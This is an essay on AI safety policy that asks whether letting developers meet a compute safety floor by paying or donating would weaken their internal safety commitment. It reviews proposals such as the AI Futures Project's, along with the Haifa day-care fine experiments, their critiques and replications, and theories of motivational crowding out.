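# Would letting AI developers pay instead of doing safety work weaken their internal commitment to safety?

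## Safety floors that a developer could meet by paying

A safety floor is the minimum amount or share of its resources that an AI developer must devote to safety research, meaning work on making AI systems behave as intended, detecting when they do not, and limiting the damage. The resource is usually compute, the chip time a company needs to train models, run experiments and serve customers. Some versions of a floor would include a payment option, which would let the developer meet some or all of the minimum by paying or donating instead of doing the work itself. Economists and psychologists have found cases in which putting a price on a duty weakened people's motivation to perform it. A payment option might similarly weaken the motivation of a developer's own staff to do safety work.

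The argument for a floor starts from competition. The economist Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, treats a developer's compute as a stock with three uses: serving customers, making models more capable, and making them safer. Chip time used for safety experiments is unavailable for the other two. The developer bears that whole loss, while a lower risk of catastrophe benefits everyone, including its rivals. Suppose two developers each give 15 percent of their compute to safety. Either could move five percentage points into better models and win customers from the other. If both do it, neither gains an advantage and both do less safety research. Each may prefer that both stay at 15 percent and still cut, because a developer that stays there alone falls behind. A common minimum prevents both from making the cut.

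How far real developers are in this position is a matter of judgement. IFP, a Washington think tank, warns that competitive pressure to invest in capabilities rather than monitoring and control could raise the risk of losing control of AI systems. It presents this as plausible reasoning, not a measured effect. The argument also holds only if the floor binds every rival that matters, and an American rule would not bind Chinese companies.

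The idea of reserving a fixed share of resources for safety predates the current debate. Gan recalls that in 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote, over four years, 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI, and that in 2024 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

### The AI Futures proposal

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *How to pace the US frontier*, which includes a safety floor that developers could meet by donating. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had just signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. The group spent about a week turning that request into concrete rules, which it calls tentative.

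The group recommends combining a safety minimum with a customer minimum to balance feasibility and safety. For example, companies would have to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research whose results they publish, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. The group notes that the customer minimum could slow development on its own, and that a safety minimum could too if the government set it high enough.

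The AI Futures Project describes the donation option in half a sentence. Companies would use their safety share "for transparent safety research or to donate it to external AI safety nonprofits." They would donate compute rather than cash. A footnote credits the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger with inspiring the proposal but adds no detail. The group does not say who would choose the nonprofits, whether a company could give away its entire share, or whether the recipients would have to publish as the company would.

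The publication requirement is meant to make the floor enforceable. A regulator would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, since much work is a mixture of both and the company knows far more about it. If the company must publish everything it does with its safety compute, the regulator has less need to distinguish the two, because a company that used this compute to improve its models would pay the full cost and share the gains with all its competitors. However, staff may keep their most advanced code out of experiments that they will have to publish, which makes the research less relevant to the systems that matter most.

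For that reason, the AI Futures Project would start the floor low, at perhaps 5 percent, so that little harm would follow if companies spent all of it on capabilities. Companies would publish results and code by default, except for material such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Outside auditors with full access to the records would rule on further redactions. Once the arrangement produced safety progress without much capabilities progress, the government would raise the floor towards 25 percent. The group also recommends pilots at 5 to 20 percent. It regards one rival design as competitive, in which developers would keep the whole minimum in-house and would not have to publish. Auditors would verify that the work is safety research and estimate how much any capabilities insights were worth to the company.

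A developer that donates compute gives up the same chips as one that uses them for its own safety research. Those chips are scarce. Gan quotes Anthropic's statement that demand for compute has historically exceeded its capacity. Donating would save researchers' time and managers' attention, and the developer wouldn't have to expose its code, but it would lose control over the research and learn less about its own models. A cash payment, by contrast, could be far cheaper or far more expensive than the work it replaces, depending on the price the government set. This literature mentions cash charges only in passing. The AI Futures Project lists taxes and subsidies among the possible ways to slow AI development, and Gan notes that the economist Charles Jones ended a 2025 paper by asking whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research.

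Two proposals from November 2026 build on the same ideas. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, asks companies to commit a quarter of their compute to safety by the time their models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score across many tests, and more after that. The strongest public model in ptd's comparison scored 169. The 25 percent figure is the midpoint of the 20 to 30 percent of capital costs that, by ptd's account, nuclear plants often devote to safety. The threshold comes from comparing Chernobyl, which did about $700 billion of damage, with the Binance theft of 2026, which did $3 to 6 billion and is ptd's candidate for the most damaging AI attack so far. If danger doubles with every five points on the index, seven or eight doublings close that gap, which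 puts the threshold a little above 200. ptd calls the doubling assumption heavily simplified and inaccurate. The nuclear analogy is loose too, since capital spending on a reactor buys protective equipment and a safety floor buys research. The post is more persuasive in its political argument for a specific demand that companies might accept and that would set a precedent.

The other proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), would cap the share of compute that companies use for capabilities research, at 15 percent in one version. Companies would disclose how they divide their compute, and auditors would check the figures. The freed compute could go to safety research or to paying customers. A developer could therefore comply without adding any safety research, a gap that a floor would fill.

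### What is law and what is only proposed

None of these minimums is law. They come from researchers, a forum post and one company's pledge. The best-known statutes on advanced AI developers are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. They impose duties such as writing safety plans, managing risks and reporting incidents, with fines for breaches. They don't set a minimum for safety spending or let developers make a payment in place of one. Dean and Larsen (2026), in the web version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest that companies first publish their compute shares in the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires, and later in a channel with real liability for false statements.

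The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, contains no floor either. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies have since accepted. By 31 December they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls in place and aim to hold a board committee meeting. These commitments concern structure and specify no budget, headcount or share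 of compute. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes the accord's statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", but a law that codified the steps as they stand would still lack a floor.

Among the more cautious policy proposals, IFP's comes closest to this idea. IFP wants the government to prepare incentives that would shift resources from the riskiest automated AI research to other work, including safety research, once the risky research crosses set thresholds. None of its 23 headline recommendations sets a minimum level of spending.

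### The case for letting developers pay

The AI Futures Project gives no separate argument for its donation route, so the case for it has to come from general economics. The closest model is in environmental law. American wetland rules let some builders who destroy a wetland pay into a restoration fund instead of restoring land themselves. The reasoning is that the public wants the wetland restored and doesn't care which firm does it.

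For AI, the argument depends on developers having different costs for the same safety work. Suppose a floor requires 100 units of safety research from each of two developers. The first has a large safety team and can do a unit for $1 million, while the second has few safety researchers and would need $3 million. If both must do the work themselves, the 200 units cost $400 million. If the second may instead pay an outside nonprofit that can do a unit for $1.5 million, the total falls to $250 million. The saving grows when a floor rises quickly. A company that had to raise the share of its compute spent on safety from 5 to 25 percent would need to find five times as much worthwhile safety work, and some of the extra compute would probably go to weak projects.

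A payment option would also give resources to independent researchers, who rarely have the compute for large experiments and have less to lose from an unwelcome finding about a company's model. Transfers are also easy to audit. It is far easier for an inspector to confirm that a nonprofit received a million hours of chip time than to confirm that a company's internal project was really about safety.

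All of this assumes that safety research is equally useful wherever it is done. That is reasonable for some work, such as developing a better general method for detecting deception in models, which helps everyone who reads about it. Other work requires access to an unreleased model or a role in the company's decision about whether to release it. An outside nonprofit without that access cannot do this work, even with plenty of compute. Where such work is needed, the $150 million saving in the example above would overstate the benefit. The nonprofit's independence is also weaker if the donor chooses the recipient and can choose another next year.

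### Prices, sanctions and motives

The distinction between a price and a sanction, which the legal economist Robert Cooter drew in "Prices and Sanctions" (1984), is central to this subject. A price is money that someone must pay to do what the law permits, while a sanction is a penalty for doing what the law forbids. A parking fee and a parking fine can both be $40, but the driver who pays the fee has done nothing wrong.

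Cooter compared how people respond to prices and sanctions. Under a price, cost rises smoothly with the conduct, so people adjust gradually and respond to changes in the price. Under a sanction, cost jumps at the line between permitted and forbidden conduct, so most people comply, and modest changes in the penalty make little difference. Cooter concluded that lawmakers should use prices where they can measure the harm but do not know how much of the activity is best, and sanctions where they know what conduct they want but cannot measure the harm of departing from it. Safety research fits neither case well. Nobody can measure the harm of devoting one percentage point less compute to safety, and the AI Futures Project's plan to begin near 5 percent and adjust shows that the right share is also unknown.

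A floor's wording determines whether the payment is a price or a sanction. A rule that lets developers either devote 25 percent to safety research or pay a set amount for each missing point sets a price, because a developer that pays has complied. If the rule instead requires 25 percent and fines developers that fall short, the fine is a sanction for breaking the law. The AI Futures donation route sets a price, since a company that donates its share has met the requirement in full. But people do not always treat a fine as a sanction. In a well-known experiment at Israeli day-care centres, parents came late more often after the centres introduced a fine.

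Results of that kind concern intrinsic motivation, which is willingness to do something for its own sake or from a sense of duty. A payment, fine or other outside incentive can reduce this motivation, which researchers call crowding out, or increase it, which they call crowding in. In substitution, by contrast, a developer's motives stay the same, but it pays instead of adding internal work because paying is cheaper.

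A numerical example helps to tell these apart. A developer's internal share is the percentage of its resources that goes to safety work by its own staff. Each percentage point of internal work costs the developer *c*, and the payment for each missing point is *p*, which is less than *c*. With no rule, the developer adds internal work until the last point is worth only *c* to it, in safer products, reputation or a satisfied conscience, say at 5 percent. Under a floor of 25 percent with a payment option, each internal point also saves the developer *p*, so it continues until the last point is worth only *c* − *p*, perhaps at 12 percent, and pays for the other 13 points. Without the payment option, it must reach 25 percent. The drop from 25 to 12 percent is substitution. That trade-off may be good or bad, but the developer still does more internal safety work than it did before the rule.

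If the developer's motives stayed the same, having to pay for each missing point would push its internal share up, so a fall below the original 5 percent would need another explanation. One possibility is crowding out, in which leaders and staff who once felt that safety was their responsibility come to feel that the payment has discharged it. The company might also take the payments out of the safety team's budget, or cut its own projects because outsiders now publish similar results. Spending figures alone would not show which of these had happened.

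Spending is also an incomplete measure of commitment. A company has no motives apart from those of the people in it, and what they do depends on its safety culture, the shared habits and expectations that determine how it treats risk when safety conflicts with other goals. It also depends on the safety team's resources, access to decisions, and power to delay or stop work. A developer could hold its internal share steady while its safety team lost the power to stop a release.

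No experiment has tested how safety floors or payment options affect motivation at an AI developer. The evidence comes from parents, donors, hospitals and others who faced a charge or a reward for something they had partly done out of duty, so applying it to AI companies requires inference. A floor could affect motivation even without a payment option, if people came to treat the minimum as all that anyone could ask of them. The relevant comparison is therefore between a floor that developers must meet with their own work and the same floor with an option to pay. The question is whether that option would reduce developers' internal commitment to safety or only move some of the spending elsewhere.

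## The day-care fine experiments

The Israeli day-care experiment is the best-known evidence that charging people for neglecting a duty can weaken their sense of that duty. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini ran it in Haifa in 1998, and late pickups roughly doubled after day-care centers began fining parents for them. Later writers on crowding out often cite the experiment, so it matters how Gneezy and Rustichini collected their data and whether anyone else has found the same effect.

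### The experiment in Haifa

In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) tested the deterrence hypothesis, which holds that adding a penalty reduces the penalised behaviour if everything else stays the same. They studied ten private day-care centres in one part of the city, each with about 35 children aged one to four. The centres closed at 16:00. When a parent was late, a teacher had to stay with the child, which the teachers did in turns as part of their job. Parents rarely arrived after 16:30. The contract parents signed at the start of the year gave the opening hours but did not mention lateness, and no centre charged for it.

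For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late pickups. At the start of the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres posted a notice on the bulletin board. It reminded parents of the closing time, said that some had been coming late, and announced a fine of 10 new Israeli shekels (NIS) per child for each pickup after 16:10. It gave no other reason and did not mention the teachers who had to wait. The fine was the same whether a parent was 11 minutes late or half an hour late. The owner added the fines to the monthly bill and kept the money. At the start of the seventeenth week, a second notice cancelled the fine without explanation, and the researchers kept counting for four more weeks. The other four centres never had a fine and served as a control group.

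The fine of NIS 10, about $2.70, was low for a penalty but about normal as a price for childcare. It was 0.7 percent of the monthly fee of NIS 1,400. Fines in Israel were NIS 75 for illegal parking, NIS 360 for leaving a dog's droppings on the street, and NIS 1,000 for driving through a red light. Drivers and dog owners often went unpunished, however, while late parents could not avoid being caught because they had to collect the child from a waiting teacher. A babysitter earned NIS 15 to 20 an hour, so a parent who came half an hour late paid the centre at least as much as a babysitter would have charged for that time.

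### What happened to lateness

Gneezy and Rustichini report the average number of late pickups per week at each centre in each period. The figures below are the means of those averages across the centres in each group.

| Late pickups per centre per week | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | During the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
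| Four control centres | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.25 |

The simplest estimate of the fine's effect is the rise from 8.0 to 16.4. But lateness might have changed anyway, with the season or as parents got to know the teachers. A difference-in-differences calculation allows for this by subtracting the change in the control group, which stands in for what would have happened without a fine:

During the fine: (16.4 − 8.0) − (9.2 − 10.0) = 8.4 + 0.8 = 9.2

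After the fine: (18.7 − 8.0) − (8.25 − 10.0) = 10.7 + 1.75 ≈ 12.5

On this estimate, the fine added about nine late pickups a week at each centre while it was in force, and the increase was larger in the month after it ended. Most parents remained punctual. With about 34 children attending five days a week, a centre had roughly 170 pickups a week, so the late share rose from about 5 percent before the fine to 10 percent during it and 11 percent in the month after.

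The rise took several weeks. In the first four weeks of the fine, the six centres averaged 6.5, 11.3, 14.2 and 17.2 late pickups. Lateness fell even more in the control centres in the first week, so the low first figure does not mean that the fine briefly worked. Parents seem to have changed their habits gradually, as they tried out the new arrangement or saw what others did.

The study had only ten centres, and their weekly counts varied widely. One centre recorded 10, 3, 14 and 9 late pickups in the four weeks before the fine, then 6, 24, 8 and 22 in the first four weeks with it. Four weeks is a short baseline for such variable counts. Even so, chance is an unlikely explanation for the overall pattern. Between the first period and the second, late pickups rose by at least 5.25 a week in every centre with the fine and by at most 0.75 in any control centre. There are 210 ways to choose six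 centres out of ten, so if the fine had made no difference, the probability of randomly choosing the six with the largest increases would be 1 in 210, or about 0.5 percent.

This calculation uses the ten centres with reported results, but the study began with twelve. According to a footnote in the published paper, Gneezy and Rustichini left out two centres because their records were incomplete. A preliminary draft from October 1998, Gneezy and Rustichini (1998), also titled *A Fine is a Price*, covers eleven centres, seven of them with the fine, and drops only one for incomplete records. The fine had no visible effect in the additional centre, which averaged 6.25 late pickups before the fine, 6.3 during it and 5 afterwards. That centre's records have no apparent gap, since the draft's regression uses 140 weekly observations from the centres with the fine, as expected from seven centres over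 20 weeks.

Gneezy and Rustichini may have found a fault in the records after writing the draft, which still had blanks for some details. The published paper does not explain the change. Leaving the centre out makes the effect look somewhat larger and more uniform. Including it lowers the difference-in-differences estimate from 9.2 to 8.0 for the period of the fine, and from about 12.5 to about 10.8 for the weeks after. The result is still very unlikely to be due to chance, because only one of the 330 possible ways to choose seven centres out of eleven would have produced a bigger gap. But the additional centre shows that the same notice and fine did not affect every group of parents alike.

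### Rubinstein's criticism

The Israeli game theorist Ariel Rubinstein doubted the counts on which this calculation depends. Bryan Caplan quoted his objections at length on Econlib, an economics website, in October 2005, and Rubinstein's essay appeared in print as *Discussion of “Behavioral Economics”* (2006). Rubinstein found it hard to believe that the experiment had gone as described, because in his experience Israel rarely enforces its rules. When he asked about the procedure, he learned that nobody had checked whether the research assistants' records were accurate. He could not get permission to talk to the teachers. He blamed the authors, whom he called overly motivated, but also the journal's referees, the behavioural economists who had publicised the paper, and himself for not having written a comment on it.

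He quotes Colin Camerer, a leading behavioural economist, as one example of how loosely people were retelling the study. Camerer described a single day-care centre that fined parents for each minute they were late. In the study, several Haifa centres charged a flat NIS 10. A charge per minute would have deterred long delays much more.

Doubts about the study have persisted. Gelman (2024), in *Freakonomics asks why is there so much fraud in academia*, published an email from Nick Brown, who investigates errors in published research. Brown pointed out that the study opens the first chapter of the bestseller *Freakonomics* and had over 3,200 citations on Google Scholar. By his account, the authors promised to put Rubinstein in touch with the centres' staff and then lost the list of names. Brown also found it suspicious that the number of children in each centre appears to stay the same for 20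 weeks, with no arrivals, departures or illness. This second point is weak because the paper gives only one enrolment figure per centre, which may simply be the number registered, as a reader of Gelman's blog replied. Changes in enrolment also could not have doubled the number of late pickups, because a centre could take only 35 children, or a few more in exceptional cases.

Rubinstein's point about the records is more serious. Teachers may have noted late parents casually before the fine and carefully once each entry was worth NIS 10 to the owner. Recorded lateness would then have risen even if parents behaved exactly as before. Gneezy and Rustichini say that centres commonly registered the names of late parents anyway, which would limit the problem without ruling it out. The final four weeks are stronger evidence against this explanation. Owners no longer had a financial reason to keep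 careful records after the fine was removed, so the counts should have fallen back, but they rose slightly. Better record-keeping would still explain the results if staff had formed a lasting habit of writing everything down. An independent check of the attendance sheets would have settled the matter, but nobody outside the project seems to have made one.

### The second study

Gneezy and Rustichini responded by running the experiment again, and described it in *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005). It covered ten centres over 18 weeks, with the same fine of NIS 10 in six and the other four as controls. This time the researchers recorded each family's lateness every week, where the first study had only totals for each centre. They also made changes that Rubinstein had suggested. Most notably, the managers agreed to let him phone them and ask about the study.

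The new report also answers his remark about enforcement. The amount of the fine, NIS 10, came from the private organisation that the centres belonged to, which recommended either no fine or one of exactly that amount. One of the two authors also interviewed some parents at random, who confirmed that the centres collected the money at the end of the month.

Lateness rose again in the six centres with the fine and stayed level in the other four. It rose further after the fine ended, and this increase was statistically significant (p = 0.0045), whereas the corresponding increase in the first study had been too small to distinguish from chance. This counts against the idea that more careful record-keeping produced the result, since the financial reason for keeping careful records had again disappeared when the fine ended.

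Families that were often late in the first four weeks were often late afterwards too, with or without a fine. In the centres that introduced a fine, lateness increased most among the families that had been late most often at the start. Chance alone would have had the opposite effect, because some of the families with the worst records in a four-week period have simply had a bad month and should improve afterwards. However, the larger increase may only reflect a higher starting point. If every family doubled its lateness, one that went from four late pickups to eight would show a larger increase than one that went from one to two. It is unclear from the report whether lateness among the often-late families also rose more in proportion. Either way, much of the increase came from parents who were already often late, and there is little sign that the most punctual parents stopped caring about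 the rule.

The second study is much less complete than the first. The report is a few pages long, with three charts but no table of the underlying counts, and it gives two slightly different dates for the start of the fine. The researchers acknowledge that their standard tests are not entirely correct for data of this kind, and they promise a more detailed analysis, which does not seem to have appeared. The report is still available on Rubinstein's website. It makes invention or gross carelessness in the first study less likely, because the researchers invited their sharpest critic to check. But the same two people ran both experiments, and whether Rubinstein made the calls is not recorded there.

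### The survey experiments

Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, a team of legal scholars and economists, tested the result by another method in *Is a fine still a price?* (2020). They recruited participants on MTurk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave them a short description of an imagined situation. In one study, participants imagined being parents at a day-care centre. In the other, they imagined being taxpayers deciding how much income to report, an example Gneezy and Rustichini had raised at the end of their paper. The team randomly assigned participants to one of two fines or to a measure that appealed to social norms, then asked how they would behave, how they thought others would behave, and which considerations mattered to them.

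The answers were the opposite of the Haifa result. Participants said they would come late less often and under-report less income with a fine, and they expected the same of other people. When the fine ended, their answers returned to where they had started. There was very little sign that a fine displaced social motives, even though participants responded to the appeal to social norms. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that the answers fit the ordinary view that fines deter.

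The vignette results are good evidence of what people expect a fine to do, but weaker evidence of what parents in Haifa did, because the participants had no child to collect, no teacher waiting and no bill at the end of the month. They also gave only a first reaction, after imagining the fine for a minute or two. The parents in Haifa hardly reacted in the first week of the real fine. They took about a month to reach their new level of lateness, and during that time they could see how staff responded and how many others came late.

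The sample may also be a problem. A reader of Gelman's blog pointed out that people who answer surveys for small payments are likely to be unusually sensitive to money, which would make any fine look effective. In a passage the same reader quoted, Metcalf and colleagues acknowledge the broader limitation that people may behave differently in real life, and say that the effect "may still exist in the field".

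The survey makes it harder to generalise from Haifa. If a fine routinely destroyed people's sense of obligation, some trace of that should have appeared in their stated reasons, and hardly any did. Asking the staff of AI companies whether a payment option would weaken their commitment to safety may also be unreliable, because if the Haifa parents are any guide, people do not predict this kind of change in themselves very well.

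### A fine that reduced lateness

Some evidence from real parents also suggests that fines can reduce lateness. In January 2013 Asnières-sur-Seine, a town near Paris, began to fine parents who collected their children late from its 32 municipal after-school centres. The working paper *La construction d’une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) found that late pickups fell by nearly 40 percent, from an average of about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 a month in 2013. The journal article *Pénalités de retard à Asnières-sur-Seine* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2016) also reports a significant fall, though it gives the period as five months, while the working paper gives a year.

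The town designed its fine differently. It first consulted the people affected and included parents in a working group. It justified the fine by the trouble that lateness caused for staff and said little about the cost, which was only about €9,000 a year. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income. As a last resort, the town could exclude the child. Deschamps and Pénin credit these features for the fine's success and suggest that the scheme may even have strengthened parents' sense of duty (crowding in).

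The two places also differed before the fine. Deschamps and Pénin estimate that only 0.6 percent of pickups in Asnières were late, against about 5 percent in Haifa. Asnières already sent a letter of reprimand to every late parent, so parents there already knew that the centres minded. In Haifa the contract did not mention lateness, and the first formal response parents saw was a $2.70 charge.

It is uncertain how much of the drop the fine caused. Asnières had no control group, so the only comparison is between one year and the next. The whole change amounts to about two fewer late pickups a month at each centre. Parents could also avoid the fine by signing a form that let the child go home alone at 18:30, which would remove the family from the count without making anyone more punctual. Because the town introduced the consultation, the justification, the scale of charges and the threat of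 exclusion together, the figures cannot show which of them mattered.

The study is therefore not a replication of the Haifa experiment and does not contradict its result. Gneezy and Rustichini never said that all fines backfire. They wrote that a very large fine would presumably stop parents from coming late. They also noted that many American centres announce large charges that rise with the length of the delay and appear to have few late parents, though they had not compared the two systems. An independent replication would need to introduce a small flat fine at randomly chosen centres and follow them for months. No one appears to have published one.

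### What survives

The fine probably increased lateness in Haifa. The effect was large, appeared in all six published centres, and appeared again in a repeat experiment with better records. The main reasons for caution are that both datasets come from the same two researchers, outsiders have not verified either, and the published paper left out a centre that showed no effect. One well-documented experiment by another team would do more to settle the question than further argument about the original.

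The claim that the damage lasts is less secure. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, part of a widely used economics textbook, describes the increase in lateness at the Haifa centres as permanent. However, the first study followed parents for only four weeks after the fine ended, and the second for three. Both found that lateness stayed high, which is surprising because parents could now come late for nothing and might have been expected to feel the old obligation again. Neither study measured whether lateness was still high a year later, when new families had arrived who had never seen the notice. This matters for a safety floor because a government might introduce a payment option as a trial, assuming that it could restore the earlier situation by withdrawing the option. The day-care studies give some reason to doubt this over a few weeks, but they did not measure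 longer-term effects.

The experiments also don't support a general rule that charging for a lapse makes it more common. In Haifa, where lateness rose, the charge was small and flat, with no justification given and no threat of anything worse. In Asnières, where lateness fell, the charge was graduated and came with a justification, a consultation and the possibility of exclusion. The two places differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove much about any single feature, but it does suggest that the design of a charge predicts its effect better than the mere fact that there is one.

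Applying this result to AI developers takes an additional step, because the Haifa experiment compared a fine with no stated consequence, while the choice for a safety floor is whether the same requirement should include a payment option. No day-care centre tested that comparison, for example by telling one group of parents that lateness was forbidden and another that they could be late for a fee. The closest parallel in AI would be a developer in a country with no safety floor that does safety work because its staff and leaders think they should, and then learns that a modest payment would satisfy the law. Whether its staff would react as the Haifa parents did depends on why those parents changed their behaviour, and Gneezy and Rustichini offered several explanations but could not choose between them.

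## How a payment can weaken a sense of duty

The fine in Haifa made lateness more expensive, yet parents came late more often. Their other reasons for being punctual must have lost more force than the ten-shekel fine added. Economists and psychologists have suggested that a charge could weaken the belief that lateness is wrong, the fear of some worse consequence, the credit people earn for being considerate, the feeling of acting by choice, or the sense of still owing something. A small model shows how large the loss has to be.

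### When a fee lowers compliance

Suppose that meeting a duty costs a person *c*, such as the trouble of leaving work early enough to reach the day-care centre by closing time. Failing has a moral cost, *m*₀, which is the guilt or embarrassment she would feel, expressed in money. Without a fee, she complies when

*c* ≤ *m*₀

Now the centre introduces a fee, *p*. If she comes late, she pays *p* and also bears whatever moral cost remains, *m*₁. She therefore complies when

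*c* ≤ *p* + *m*₁

The highest cost she will bear in order to be punctual has moved from *m*₀ to *p* + *m*₁. If her conscience works as before, *m*₁ equals *m*₀ and the limit rises by *p*, which is ordinary deterrence. If the moral cost shrinks, the limit falls whenever *p* + *m*₁ is less than *m*₀, or

*m*₀ − *m*₁ > *p*

Suppose a parent would give up 40 shekels to avoid the guilt of collecting her child late. After a late fee of 10 shekels is introduced, she would give up only 15 to avoid the guilt. Including the fee, the most she would give up to be on time falls from 40 to 25. On a day when leaving on time would cost her 30, she used to be punctual, but now she comes late and pays the fee.

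A large enough fee always deters in this model. Moral cost cannot fall below zero, so a fee can remove at most *m*₀, and any fee above *m*₀ outweighs the loss. In the example, a fee of 50 would leave her more punctual than she was before, even if it removed all her guilt. Strassmair (2008) found a similar pattern in a laboratory experiment where participants could steal from one another's earnings. Stronger penalties led to more stealing, except at very high levels, where they deterred it. Selfish participants, whose *m*₀ was presumably close to zero, stole less as the penalty grew, while penalties led fair-minded participants to steal more. An average over both types could therefore show no effect.

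Standard economic theory sets *m*₁ equal to *m*₀. Gächter, Kaiser and Königstein (2025) call this assumption separability in *Incentives crowd out voluntary cooperation*. It means that an incentive adds to what people would do voluntarily without changing their willingness to do it. Each explanation of crowding out is a reason separability might not hold.

### A wrong becomes a purchase

The best-known explanation is in the title of *A Fine is a Price*. Before the fine, parents may have seen a teacher who stayed late as generous and felt they should not abuse her patience. The fine put a price on her time. People try not to accept a favour too often, but they buy a service whenever they think it is worth the money. On this account, *m*₁ falls well below *m*₀ because parents come to see lateness as a service they buy rather than a favour, not because they become less considerate in general.

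Gneezy and Rustichini explained their results with three social norms. The first is that people should limit the favours they accept but can buy as much as they like. The second is that people can treat a fine as a price. The third, "Once a commodity, always a commodity," was meant to explain why lateness stayed high after the fine was removed. They admitted that using three norms to explain three facts was inelegant, and looked for independent support in another of their experiments. They paid participants NIS 60 to answer 50 questions from an IQ test. Some groups were also offered NIS 0.10, NIS 1 or NIS 3 for each correct answer, while one group was told nothing about further payment. The group offered NIS 0.10 did worse than all the others, including the group with no bonus. The mention of a trivial sum seems to have made participants see the task as a badly paid job rather than something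 they owed the researchers.

Other researchers have asked people more directly how they see the decision. Tenbrunsel and Messick (1999), in *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation*, found that weak sanctions produced less cooperation than no sanctions, and that sanctions prompted people to see a business decision where they had previously seen an ethical one. Rees, Tenbrunsel and Diekmann (2022), in *It's Just Business*, found that people who see a business decision differ from those who see an ethical one in how they weigh costs against benefits, how concerned they are for others, and how abstractly they think about the decision. Changing these habits of thought in an experiment made participants more or less willing to misrepresent facts. This suggests that the business frame causes harm by changing how people think, and that reminding them of the people affected could offset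 some of that harm.

If the effect of a charge depends on what it means to people, describing the same charge differently should change its effect. Kurz, Thomas and Fonseca (2014), in *A fine is a more effective financial deterrent when framed retributively*, told people who had signed up for an experiment that latecomers would pay a fine, and recorded when they arrived. The researchers described the fine as either compensation or punishment, and said that they would collect it either privately or in public. Punctuality improved only when the fine was both punitive and public. In a second study, which used imagined scenarios, the punitive description did less than the compensatory one to undermine the belief that lateness was immoral. Unlike the fine in Haifa, though, the compensatory fine did not make lateness worse. Rizzolli and Tremewan (2018) suggest that part of the problem may be money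 itself. People can regard a fine as a "cost of doing business", while a non-monetary punishment may carry a stronger moral message.

The most direct test, *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab* (Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup, 2019), varied who received the money. Participants received payment in advance for a task. Those who broke the contract kept the payment and left a partner with extra work. One version had no fine for breaking the contract, another had a low fine, and a third had a fine in proportion to the extra work. Average performance was the same in all three because the fines had opposite effects on two groups. Participants whom a separate measure had identified as pro-social complied less when there was a fine, and the more selfish ones complied more. In these versions, the partner received the fine. When the experimenter received it instead, so that nobody could see it as payment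 for the partner's trouble, the pro-social participants complied more.

Kornhauser and colleagues take this as causal evidence that people treat a fine as a price. The result may also arise because money that goes to the partner repairs part of the harm, which gives a person who cares about the partner's welfare good reason to feel less guilty. In that case, *m* would fall without any confusion about what is permitted. In Haifa, the owner kept the fines, so any parents who felt that they had compensated the waiting teacher were mistaken.

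### The fine shows the worst that can happen

Parents could also have become less punctual even if their sense of duty had not changed. Their agreement with the centre was an incomplete contract, which did not say what would happen if they came late. A parent could imagine anything from a cool look to the loss of the child's place. Let *e* be the expected harm to her from these unstated consequences. She complies when *c* ≤ *m* + *e*. If the centre then announces a fine of *p*, and she believes that nothing worse will follow, *p* replaces *e*. Compliance falls if *e* was greater than *p*, even though *m* is the same.

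Gneezy and Rustichini modeled this as a game between one owner and a group of parents. The owner is either severe or mild, with equal probability, and the parents do not know which. A severe owner can exclude a child, while a mild owner can at most charge a fine. Either can also do nothing for free, but acting has a fixed cost. The game repeats indefinitely. In each round the owner moves first, and then every parent decides how late to be. Lateness is worth more to a parent than the fine, but far less than the child's place.

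The parents settle at a modest level of lateness, just low enough that neither a severe nor a mild owner finds it worthwhile to act. They don't come later because the owner might be severe and exclude them. If exclusion would cost a parent the equivalent of NIS 1,000, for example, an even chance of it is an expected loss of NIS 500, which is more than an extra half-hour is worth to any parent. If lateness rose, a severe owner would have to exclude someone, because parents would otherwise conclude that she was mild and come later still. A mild owner would expect parents to realize she was mild, so she would charge the fine to recover some of her costs.

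In this game only a mild owner charges fines, so when a fine appears, parents lower their estimate of the chance of exclusion from one half to zero. The worst they now face is a fine that costs less than lateness is worth to them, so they come as late as they like. They continue after the owner withdraws the fine because they still know that the owner is mild. Lateness in the game is therefore low at first, rises during the fine and stays high afterwards, as it did in Haifa. The researchers in Haifa had chosen to introduce the fine, as Gneezy and Rustichini acknowledge, but parents did not know that.

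The game's weak point is its assumption that each owner has only one penalty available. A real owner who can exclude a child can also charge a fine, perhaps as a warning, so a fine doesn't prove that the owner is mild. Asnières threatened both a fine and exclusion, and lateness there fell. The game also has parents jumping straight to maximum lateness, which they did not do in Haifa. Gneezy and Rustichini's informal version is easier to believe. It says that parents gradually tested what the centre would tolerate and met no reaction beyond the fine.

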